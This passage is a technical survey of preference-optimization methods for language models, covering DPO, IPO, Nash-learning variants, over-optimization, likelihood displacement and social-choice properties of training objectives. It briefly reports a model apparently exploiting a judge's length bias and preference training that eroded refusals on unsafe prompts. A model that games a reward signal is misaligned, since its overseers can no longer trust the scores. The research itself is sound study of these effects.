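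Zhang and colleagues' results with the Bradley–Terry judge are the most informative. That judge gives every response a scalar reward, so its preferences cannot form a cycle, and without a KL penalty the Nash policy is to give the highest-scoring response. INPO still beat DPO by 9.3 points, and that gain did not come from the ability to handle preferences that a scalar reward cannot represent. The pull towards the reference policy contributed about 2 points. The squared error's finite target may explain much of the rest, since DPO has no such target on these pairs.

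Implementation affects results about as much as the choice of loss does. Wu and colleagues evaluated an iterative DPO model that the company Snorkel had trained from the same starting point, with the same prompts, judge and number of rounds. It scored 26.4%, 4 points above their own DPO model and 2 below SPPO. Tsai and colleagues found that switching between two learning rates changed a model's win rate by 5 to 10 points. Their SPPO and online DPO runs, which had little tuning, ended slightly below the starting model, and they draw no conclusions about either method from these runs.

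Practical DNO cannot settle the question, because its loss is DPO's. Its results are evidence for the sampling and selection procedure around the loss.

### Fresh samples

Rosset and colleagues trained the same starting model with offline DPO on UltraFeedback's existing comparisons. The model reached 19.5% after four passes through the data, compared with 22.6% after three rounds of DNO. Offline DPO therefore achieved about three quarters of DNO's improvement over the starting model without fresh samples.

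They then pooled all the pairs from DNO's three rounds, shuffled them, and trained the original model on them once. The responses and labels were unchanged, but the later pairs no longer came from the model being trained. The win rate dropped to 18.6%, which is good evidence that the order of sampling and training matters. However, the model trained on the pooled pairs had the best MT-Bench score in the comparison, at 7.70 against DNO's 7.48.

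More samples per prompt seem to add little. When Tsai and colleagues varied the number from one to seven, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. The model scored 44.9% with one sample, even though the procedure could then compare that sample only with GPT-4o's response and could not estimate how often a response beats the current policy. In SPPO, estimating win rates against two responses instead of five lowered the final score only from 28.5% to 28.3%.

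Sampling only from the current model can also miss good answers that the model rarely produces. If the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, five samples will include it about once in 2,000 attempts. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* shows that standard iterative Nash methods can perform exponentially worse as the KL penalty weakens, because their policy updates do not explore enough. Its method adds a term resembling supervised fine-tuning and a separate policy that searches for strong opponents.

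In DNO, the judge's own response partly solves this problem by adding answers the model would rarely write. When Tsai and colleagues left out GPT-4o's responses, the length-controlled win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, almost exactly the score of their offline DPO model. The two runs used different data and amounts of training, so the match may be a coincidence. Training on GPT-4o's answers also teaches the model to imitate GPT-4o, which has nothing to do with the game.

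### What the judge contributes

Replacing the Bradley–Terry reward model with the pairwise preference model raised INPO's score on AlpacaEval by 5.0 points and iterative DPO's by 0.2. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 3.1 and 5.4 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for modeling general preferences. But the pairwise model is also more accurate on RewardBench, where a scalar reward could in principle score perfectly, so a more accurate Bradley–Terry model might have produced the same gains.

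Tsai and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for the ratings. The smaller Llama model's score against GPT-4o then rose by 8.4 points, compared with 13.6 when GPT-4o supplied the ratings. Better ratings from GPT-4o could explain the difference, but so could bias, since GPT-4o also judged the final evaluation. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement of judges' bias toward models trained on related data. The average effect was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the two models belonged to the same family. Rosset and colleagues' experiments have a similar overlap, because GPT-4-Turbo supplied responses, ratings and the AlpacaEval judgments.

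The judge can also bring back the assumptions that the game was supposed to remove. When INPO uses a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge, the game's payoffs come from that model. DNO's judge has no explicit Bradley–Terry model, but it gives each response a single score, and every training pair follows the order of those scores. Rosset and colleagues call the judge a "best-effort general preference model" because it reads the responses side by side. A response's score can therefore depend on the others in the list, but the scores still put each list in order, so they cannot represent a cycle among three of its responses.

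SPPO's judge, PairRM, can represent cyclic preferences because it takes both responses as input and predicts a probability for each pair. SPPO then trains only on the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. It also uses PairRM's probabilities directly. In the two-response version with η = 1,000, a predicted preference of 95% sets the winner's target at 225, and one of 70% sets it at 100. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes these preference margins as uncalibrated and adjusts them according to how similar in meaning the two responses are.

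Judges biased towards long responses can distort training and evaluation. PairRM rated the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, but GPT-4 Turbo ranked them the other way round on AlpacaEval. The IPO model's responses averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163, and Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's length bias. DNO's average response length rose from 162 to 671 words after its first round, then fell to 361. In Tsai and colleagues' runs with Mistral, it grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

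Length-controlled scores reduce this problem, but they can create apparent gains. Removing GPT-4o's responses lowered the raw win rate by only 0.9 points but the length-controlled rate by 6.9. The full version's responses were twice as long, at 5,324 characters on average, so most of its advantage depends on how the regression treats length. Tsai and colleagues had not checked whether the adjustment is reliable for responses that long.

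## Do bounded losses over-optimise less than DPO in practice?

Unlike the iterative methods of the last section, offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, so a model can drift towards responses that nobody has compared. Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the objective still improves while true quality falls. IPO's finite target for the margin ought to help prevent it. In experiments, IPO drifts less than DPO at the same penalty setting, but after careful tuning the best models from the two methods are about equally good. IPO and DPO share several causes of over-optimization that have little to do with the size of the margin.

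### Win rate against distance from the reference

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, each at seven values of β. They measured each model's KL divergence from the reference policy and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge how often its summaries of 256 held-out posts beat the human-written ones. The models are small and old by now, so the pattern of results matters more than the scores.

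With all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference, then fell. The curves fit a formula that earlier work had found for RLHF,

win rate = d·(a − b·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and any further movement makes the model worse. With a weak penalty, most models peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require many repetitions of the same comparisons.

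IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two losses and stayed closer to the reference at the same β. The largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimization. This supports the argument for a finite target, which in these experiments was an implied reward gap of 1, set by the loss (βh − 1)². However, part of the difference comes from comparing the methods at equal β, and a developer who wants DPO to stay closer to the reference can raise β or stop earlier. The test set also had only 256 posts, so sampling error alone can move a win rate near 50% by about 6 points in either direction.

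SLiC's result complicates the explanation, because its loss, max(0, 1 − βh), also reaches zero at an implied gap of 1, yet SLiC behaved much like DPO. Unlike SLiC, which has no gradient past the target, IPO pulls the margin back if it overshoots. Overshooting is likely because the network's parameters are shared, so training on one pair changes the margins of others. The pull back towards the target may therefore matter more than the target itself, although Rafailov and colleagues did not test this.

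They also tried adding a length penalty to DPO, since DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long answers in its data. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop the decline. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly predicted its win rate for any of the three methods, so a developer could not use either to detect the decline.

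### Comparisons after tuning

Over-optimization matters less if a developer can find the peak and stop there. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared the best results that eight offline losses could reach. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The table shows five of the eight. Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while pointwise losses also depend on each score separately.

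| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fine-tuned model) | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |

DPO and IPO perform about equally well on both tests. With 500 summaries and a margin of error of about 2 points on Arena-Hard, a small difference could have gone undetected, but not a difference as large as readers might expect from the early arguments for IPO. This result is consistent with the earlier curves, because IPO can be safer at a badly chosen setting and still have no advantage at the best one.

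The clearer division was between pairwise and pointwise losses. On the 8-billion-parameter model, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones on every measure. If the eight losses were ranked at random, the chance of this split would be 1 in 70. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same pattern, but on the 3-billion-parameter models the two groups performed about equally.

KTO was not among the eight, but the closely related APO-Zero was. Its loss is −σ(βr) for the chosen response and σ(βr) for the rejected one, where r is the response's log-ratio. Apart from a constant, this is KTO's loss on paired data with equal weights and a reference point fixed at zero. Fixing the reference point lowered KTO's scores in the tests described earlier, so KTO might do better than APO-Zero. KTO is also harder to compare fairly because it has more settings to tune. *Intrinsic Mutual Information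 as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) counts one for IPO, two for SLiC and three for KTO, so the same number of training runs covers KTO's options less thoroughly.

### Summing or averaging log-probabilities

IPO comparisons can also go wrong because of how the code computes the margin. In IPO's derivation, the margin uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that dividing this sum by the response's length often makes training more stable, although the result is no longer the logarithm of a true probability.

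Averaging over tokens instead of summing changes the margin that IPO targets for the whole response. At τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5. If both responses have 300 tokens and the code averages, a margin of 5 per token becomes 1,500 for the whole response. Keeping the whole-response margin at 5 would require an average of 1/60, and so τ = 30. Two experiments that both report IPO at τ = 0.1 may therefore have used whole-response targets that differ by a factor of 300. When the responses differ in length, no single change of τ makes averaging and summing equivalent.

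Averaging changes DPO's loss too, but unlike IPO's, that loss doesn't set a fixed target for the margin. A poor score for IPO at one value of τ is therefore weak evidence against the method unless researchers also report how they computed the margin and try a wide range of settings.

### What the margin leaves free

Both DPO and IPO constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. Suppose a model can give three responses, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which y beat y'. Nobody compared the third response, z.

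| Policy | y | y' | z | Log-ratio margin, y over y' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| First trained policy | 39.7% | 0.3% | 60% | 5 |
| Second trained policy | 2% | 0.01% | 98% | 5 |

The first trained policy does what a developer would want, whereas the second makes the preferred response ten times rarer and moves almost all the probability to z. At τ = 0.1, both have an IPO loss of zero. Their DPO losses are also equal (0.47 at β = 0.1), although further DPO training would keep widening the margin for both. The KL-penalised objective behind IPO has different values for the two policies, but the pairwise loss recovers that objective only if the comparisons cover every response.

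Rafailov and colleagues give an even simpler case, with two opposite votes on the same pair. DPO's loss is lowest whenever y and y' have the same probability ratio to the reference. If the reference gives y, y' and z equal probability, a policy that splits evenly between y and y' fits as well as one that almost always gives z. The same is true of IPO, whose best margin is also zero. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree. Training with DPO, IPO or SLiC moved a large share of the network's probability to paths that were not in the comparison, at all three values of β they tried.

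Fisch and colleagues proved that, when each pair has one label, some of DPO's solutions give the preferred responses almost no probability. In the same case, IPO's solutions have a fixed, finite ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. The rejected response therefore can't vanish relative to the preferred one, but IPO doesn't limit how improbable both can become during training.

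Their distillation method can constrain the unseen responses because it doesn't need votes on them. A reward model can score y and z as easily as y and y'. If it scores y and z equally, the target margin between them is zero, while the second trained policy in the table has a margin of −2.8. Fisch and colleagues prove that fitting these targets over a sufficiently diverse set of responses gives the same policy as RLHF with that reward model. On biased preference data, distillation outperformed both IPO and DPO. Distillation still depends on how accurate the reward model is for responses that annotators did not compare.

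### When both probabilities fall

Different policies can fit the same margin, and training doesn't select among them at random. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which responses gain probability during training. They define likelihood displacement as a decrease in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss falls. This can be harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, but it can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

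In one experiment, models were each trained on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and sharply raised the probability of "Yes". IPO gave similar results.

The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, h, called a hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, W, and its score is the inner product of W and h. Training widens the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never" by moving h in the direction W(No) − W(Never). This raises the score of every token whose list points the same way, whether or not it appeared in the data.

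A made-up case in two dimensions shows how "Yes" can gain probability. W is (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". The first number roughly represents agreement, and it is lower for "Never" because "Never" is a stronger disagreement than "No". The direction of training is (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1, 1). One full step changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +4. If the model starts at 85% "No", 5% "Never" and 10% "Yes", it ends at 5% "No", 0.04% "Never" and 95% "Yes".

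The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 2 in this example. IPO's target at τ = 0.1 is 5, so IPO would push the model further in the same direction. At τ = 1, the target is 0.5, and training would stop with "No" at 69% and "Yes" at 28%. A bounded loss can therefore limit displacement, but only by limiting how much the model learns from the pair, and the probability still moves towards the wrong answer. Razin and colleagues' theory covers any convex, differentiable loss on the difference in log-probabilities, including DPO and IPO, and extends to SLiC with minor changes.

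For longer responses, their theory links displacement to the similarity between the two responses' hidden embeddings. To compute the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, they sum the embeddings over each response's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores. The preferred responses' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores, with both IPO and DPO. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

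Displacement can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and trained models with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so the two responses in a pair were often very similar. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. So did adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, but filtering produced more refusals. Filtering changes only the data, so it could be used with IPO too.

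The log-probability of preferred responses can fall even while the policy is improving. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on these responses before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio of the responses is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which must fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, win rates at first improved as this average fell, and only later declined. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether probability is moving to better or worse responses.

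Pointwise losses address the problem more directly, because they respond to a fall in the preferred response's own probability. In the three-response table, Cal-DPO's loss would penalise the second policy, because it sets a separate positive target for the log-ratio of y. Yet Cal-DPO scored below DPO and IPO on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use part of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't help rank the responses. If so, pointwise losses give developers control over individual probabilities but a less accurate ranking, at least on tasks of moderate difficulty.

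### Responses that the data do not cover

Even when the model learns rewards for every response, those rewards are unreliable for responses that rarely appear in the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy away from such responses. They measure how well the reference policy's data cover another policy π with the coverage coefficient

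C = the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y from π.

It equals 1 when the two policies are the same and becomes very large when π often gives responses that the reference almost never gives.

Suppose the reference policy gives a response with probability one in a million, and a new policy gives it 10% of the time, leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The coverage coefficient is about 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 1.06 because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for the change is 0.106, so overestimating the response's reward by 1.1 is enough to make the change look worthwhile.

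Huang and colleagues add the χ² divergence, which is the coverage coefficient minus 1 up to a constant factor, to the KL penalty. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO's implied reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, while χPO's is β times the sum of the ratio and its logarithm, so the loss no longer depends only on the log-ratio margin. In the three-response table, both trained policies have a margin of 5 under DPO and IPO. Under χPO, the first policy has 7.0 and the second has 5.1, so the first, which keeps the preferred response common, has the lower loss.

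In their main theorem, Huang and colleagues show that χPO's guarantee requires only enough data to cover the policy the developer wants to match. The existing guarantees for DPO and RLHF require enough to cover every policy the model could represent, including bad ones. They also prove that adding a fine-tuning term to DPO, the kind of remedy that Razin and colleagues tested, does not provide χPO's guarantee for general policy classes. The term can still help on particular datasets, as it did with refusals.

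IPO's exact objective limits the damage from a mistaken score. At τ = 0.1, the odds between two responses can rise by a factor of at most e^10, so the one-in-a-million response can reach a probability of only about 2%. With DPO's objective at β = 0.1, a reward 2 higher than that of every other response would raise that response's probability to 99.8%. But IPO's limit holds for the ideal policy, and its loss on a fixed dataset does not enforce the limit for responses missing from that dataset, as the three-response example shows.

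χPO itself assumes that annotators follow Bradley–Terry. Huang and colleagues prove that without a reward, when the goal is a Nash policy for general preferences, no algorithm can achieve the same guarantee from data that cover only the target policy. One reason this is harder is that a Nash policy has to hold up against every rival, so the data must say something about the rivals too. Their self-play version of χPO needs a stronger form of coverage, though still much weaker than covering every policy.

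### Too few parameters

All the failures so far involve missing or limited data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with a different cause. Even with unlimited Bradley–Terry votes, DPO lowers the expected reward because the policy has too few parameters to express the rewards.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The policy being trained has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising B's probability relative to C's therefore lowers A's. If 90% of the comparisons are between B and C, and the other two pairs make up 5% each, most comparisons favour a higher θ because B usually beats C.

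| Method | A | B | C | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 16% | 54% | 30% | 0.87 |
| IPO, τ = 0.25 | 17% | 53% | 30% | 0.87 |
| RLHF with the true rewards, β = 1 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |
| AuxDPO, β = 1 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |

DPO lowers the average reward by making the best response rarer. The paper works through this example for DPO, but the argument also applies to IPO. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO is equivalent to linear regression for log-linear policies like this one. The regression fits θ to the target margins over all comparisons, so the most common pair dominates the result. If most comparisons had been between A and B, both methods would have moved towards A. RLHF avoids the problem because its second stage maximises the average reward of the policy's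 own responses, whichever pairs annotators compared.

AuxDPO, the paper's proposed fix, adds an adjustable number to each response's implied reward during training. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that would not change the direction of RLHF's first step. In the example, A and B must receive the same adjustment. Setting θ to −0.5 gives A an implied reward 1 higher than B's, and an adjustment of 1.5 for both puts them at the right distance from C. The rewards then fit every vote exactly, so the mix of pairs no longer matters. AuxDPO is guaranteed to match RLHF only for large β, which is why it falls short of RLHF in the table.

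Tests on real models favour AuxDPO, and IPO usually scores between AuxDPO and DPO when the test differs from the training data. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions on the MMLU-Pro benchmark correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were closer, at 46.6%, 47.2% and 52.0% respectively. IPO's larger lead over DPO in the first test is consistent with less over-optimization. But IPO did not help in another test, where Qwen3-0.6B became about 8% less accurate on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback with either IPO or DPO.

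These gains do not show that a shortage of parameters limits DPO in large models. AuxDPO's extra numbers belong to individual training responses, so they could also fit mistaken labels that would otherwise change the policy. Repeating the experiment with several votes per pair would help separate the two explanations. Mistaken labels would be rarer, so AuxDPO's advantage should shrink if it comes mainly from fitting them.

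## Whom does each objective favour when people disagree?

The preference probability p(y ≻ y') is an average over people, so it can hide how strongly each person feels. Two developers who know every probability exactly can still train policies that please different people if they choose different objectives.

### Two averages of the same opinions

Suppose 51% of people value response A over response B by 1 unit, and the other 49% value B over A by 10. On average, B is better by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1 = 4.39 units. If everyone always picks the response they value more, A wins 51% of comparisons.

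If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with those same gaps, people in the first group pick A only 73% of the time, and people in the second group almost never do. A then wins about 37% of comparisons (0.51 × 0.73) and B about 63%. The table assumes a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability.

| | People choose without noise | Each person follows Bradley–Terry |
| --- | --- | --- |
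| A's share of the votes | 51% | 37% |
| Fitted reward gap, A over B | 0.04 | −0.52 |
| DPO or RLHF, β = 0.1, answers A | 60% | 0.5% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1, answers A | 52% | 22% |
| Nash policy without a penalty answers A | 100% | 0% |

People's values are the same in both columns. When votes are noisy, people with mild preferences vote for the other side more often than people with strong ones, so the votes contain some information about preference strength. A keeps its majority only if people in the first group pick it at least 98% of the time.

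The fitted gap of 0.52 in B's favour is far below the true average of 4.39, but more noise would bring it closer. With ten times as much noise, B would win 60% of the votes, and the fitted gap, converted back to the original units, would be 4.07. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so weak signals add up in proportion to their strength. It flattens further out, so someone who prefers B by 10 units has barely more influence than someone who prefers it by 5.

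We can infer how strong people's preferences are from the noise in their answers only if people with equally strong preferences answer equally noisily. Suppose the first group's preference is also 10 units strong, but the group answers ten times as carelessly. The votes would stay the same, but A would now be better on average by 0.2 units.

### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they had in mind or a momentary lapse. A Bradley–Terry fit has to average over this context, and the resulting rewards rank responses by Borda score.

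Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing the information and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10, so mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average. This time, the minority is outvoted even if every user's votes are noisy and follow Bradley–Terry, because the information gets only 42% of the votes. Making it more valuable to the low-income students would barely raise that share, since they already vote for it almost every time.

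Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fit ranks responses by Borda score rather than by total utility. If people choose without further noise, a response's Borda score is the share of the alternatives that each person likes less, averaged over everyone. A person's top choice therefore counts the same whether they love it or only narrowly prefer it.

A reward fit ranks responses by average utility if hidden context shifts each response's utility by an independent random amount from the same well-behaved distribution. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because income changes the value of that response far more than the others. When the condition fails, no method can always recover the order from comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different utilities can produce the same votes. In the 51–49 example, noise-free votes would look the same if the responses differed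 by 10 units of utility for the majority and 1 for the minority, but A would then be the better response.

They propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread indicates disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A standard reward model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful response to a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A model that predicted distributions, and judged each response by the bottom 1% of its scores, preferred the harmful response on 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Judging by the worst scores gives the stricter criterion nearly a veto. That suits safety, but on matters of taste it would let a small group that dislikes an answer override everyone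 else.

### How much average welfare votes can recover

Since votes cannot always identify the response with the highest average utility, a natural question is how much a method can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt a measure from voting theory to answer it. Each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by their own Bradley–Terry model,

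probability of choosing y = σ(k·(u(y) − u(y'))),

where k is the same for everyone and measures how consistently people choose. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's own policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and treats each prompt separately.

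Nash learning has a distortion of exactly

(k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

and the proof is short. Write U for average utility and ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k for the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and k. The slope at zero is ¼, the steepest anywhere, and it follows that

p(y ≻ y') − ½ ≤ k·(¼·U(y) − ℓ·U(y')).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over both policies' responses therefore gives ¼·U(Nash) ≥ ℓ·U(best), so U(best)/U(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the formula above.

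| k | Chance of choosing a worthless response over an ideal one | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO, no KL constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

At k = 4.6, Nash learning keeps at least 43% of the best achievable average utility, while RLHF and DPO, equivalent in this setting, keep at least 18%. Their true distortion is below the upper bound this 18% implies, but for large k it is at least about twice that of Nash learning. IPO shares the bounds for RLHF and DPO when there is no constraint or penalty, because all three methods then pick the response with the highest Borda score.

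If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning. Suppose k = 4.6 and 19% of people give one response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 81% give that response 0 and every other response 0.1. Every vote between two responses then splits almost evenly. The first response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but the votes can't be used to tell them apart.

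A KL constraint makes the worst case for RLHF much worse. Consider three responses, again with k = 4.6:

| | Utility to 96% of people | Utility to 4% of people | Average | Win rate against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

If 99% of the compared responses are copies of C, the fit ranks B above A because B does slightly better against C. This does harm if the reference policy splits between A and B and almost never gives C, and the KL budget is too small to change that. RLHF then moves nearly all its probability to B, although A is worth five times as much on average. If the policy could answer C, the ranking would be harmless. In a version with k = 10, a minority of 1 in 5,000 is enough to cause the failure, and A is worth about 500 times as much as B. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can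 grow exponentially with k in this way. The distortion can be unlimited at any k if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

Nash learning avoids the mistake because A beats B in 70% of direct comparisons. However, only about 1 in 20,000 comparisons in this dataset is between A and B, so a real preference model's estimate for that pair would be a guess. The error term in the theorem for finite data grows as the rarest response becomes rarer.

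The welfare guarantee also depends on Bradley–Terry, applied to each person instead of to the population. The guarantee no longer holds if people's choices have no noise. In the first column of the 51–49 example, the Nash policy always answers A. If the largest utility is 1, A has an average utility of 0.051, compared with 0.49 for B.

### Majority rule

Another defence of the Nash policy does not depend on utilities. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the Nash policy without a KL penalty is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. The result still holds if indifferent people pick at random, because their votes then count as half for each side.

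The paper's main example has five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. A majority ranks blue first, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always answers blue. Across the three pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 of the 15 votes, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red has the highest Borda score and reward-based training favours it. If green is removed, reward-based training favours blue instead, even though nobody ranked green first.

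Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, trained on 2,048 synthetic comparisons. RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red, while the self-play algorithm SPO produced one that answered blue. Without green, both answered blue. When the rankings formed a symmetric cycle, SPO's model gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF's settled on one of them. The experiment gives little evidence of how often annotators' rankings look like these.

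Red may be a better choice than blue, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while two people in five like blue least. If a second choice is worth half as much as a first, red has the higher average utility.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask which games lead to policies that follow majority preferences when no single response beats all the others. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. It contains only the Condorcet winner if one response beats all the others, and the whole cycle if the top responses beat one another in a cycle. A method is Smith consistent if its policy produces only responses in the Smith set.

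They consider games in which the first player receives Ψ(p(y ≻ y')), where Ψ is continuous at ½, and assume that no pair is tied. The game is Smith consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½).

The payoff for a loss must be lower than for a tie, and a win must raise the payoff, relative to a tie, by exactly as much as the corresponding loss lowers it. The plain win rate and the log-odds that RLHF implicitly uses both meet these conditions. IPO also uses the win rate but can still rank the Condorcet winner second, so the guarantee of majority rule comes from playing against an opponent who can choose any response.

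The choice of Ψ still affects the mixture inside the Smith set. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, the mixture answers C 57% of the time with the win rate and 64% with the log-odds. As A's majority over B approaches 100%, the log-odds mixture approaches always answering C, so unbounded payoffs cause problems in games as well.

Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use break the second condition because their predictions for the two orders of a pair do not add up to one. A KL penalty breaks Smith consistency in a different way, by giving some probability to every response the reference policy might produce.

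### Duplicates and dishonest votes

Language models can express one answer in many wordings, so a good rule should not depend on the number of wordings in the dataset. Borda scores do depend on this number, because duplicates change the comparison distribution. In the colour example, if blue appears in four equally common wordings and the other colours in one each, blue overtakes red even though people's preferences are the same. Maximal lotteries are unaffected. If the duplicated answer belongs to a cycle, its copies split the probability it had before.

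Borda scores also reward dishonest votes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose the two people who like red best really prefer blue to green. Their honest votes would give blue 8 wins and red 7. They can make red win by pretending to like blue least.

The same lie doesn't affect the Nash policy, which depends on the direct vote between red and blue whenever one of them is the Condorcet winner. But people can still gain by lying when majority preferences form a cycle. In the cycle above, a larger majority for A over B makes the policy answer C more often, so people whose favourite is C gain by voting for A over B even if they prefer B.

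### A share for every view

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to majority rule itself. They use the term preference collapse for cases in which minority views all but vanish, as they do when a policy maximises the reward without a penalty. Their alternative is preference matching, where the policy's probabilities are

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / (the sum of e^(r(y')) over all responses y').

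With two responses, this policy gives each one exactly as often as people choose it. This requirement applies only to prompts with no single correct answer.

A KL penalty does not make the policy match the split in people's preferences, even when the reward model is perfect. With β = 1 and a 51–49 split, if the reference policy gives the minority's answer 1% of the time, the trained policy gives it just under 1% of the time. Xiao and colleagues look for a different penalty. Suppose the policy maximises the sum of π(y)·(r(y) + R(π(y))) over responses y, for some unknown function R. At the maximum, r plus the derivative of π·R(π) must be the same for every response. Matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant, so the derivative of π·R(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the policy's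 responses is the policy's entropy, and its weight has to be exactly 1.

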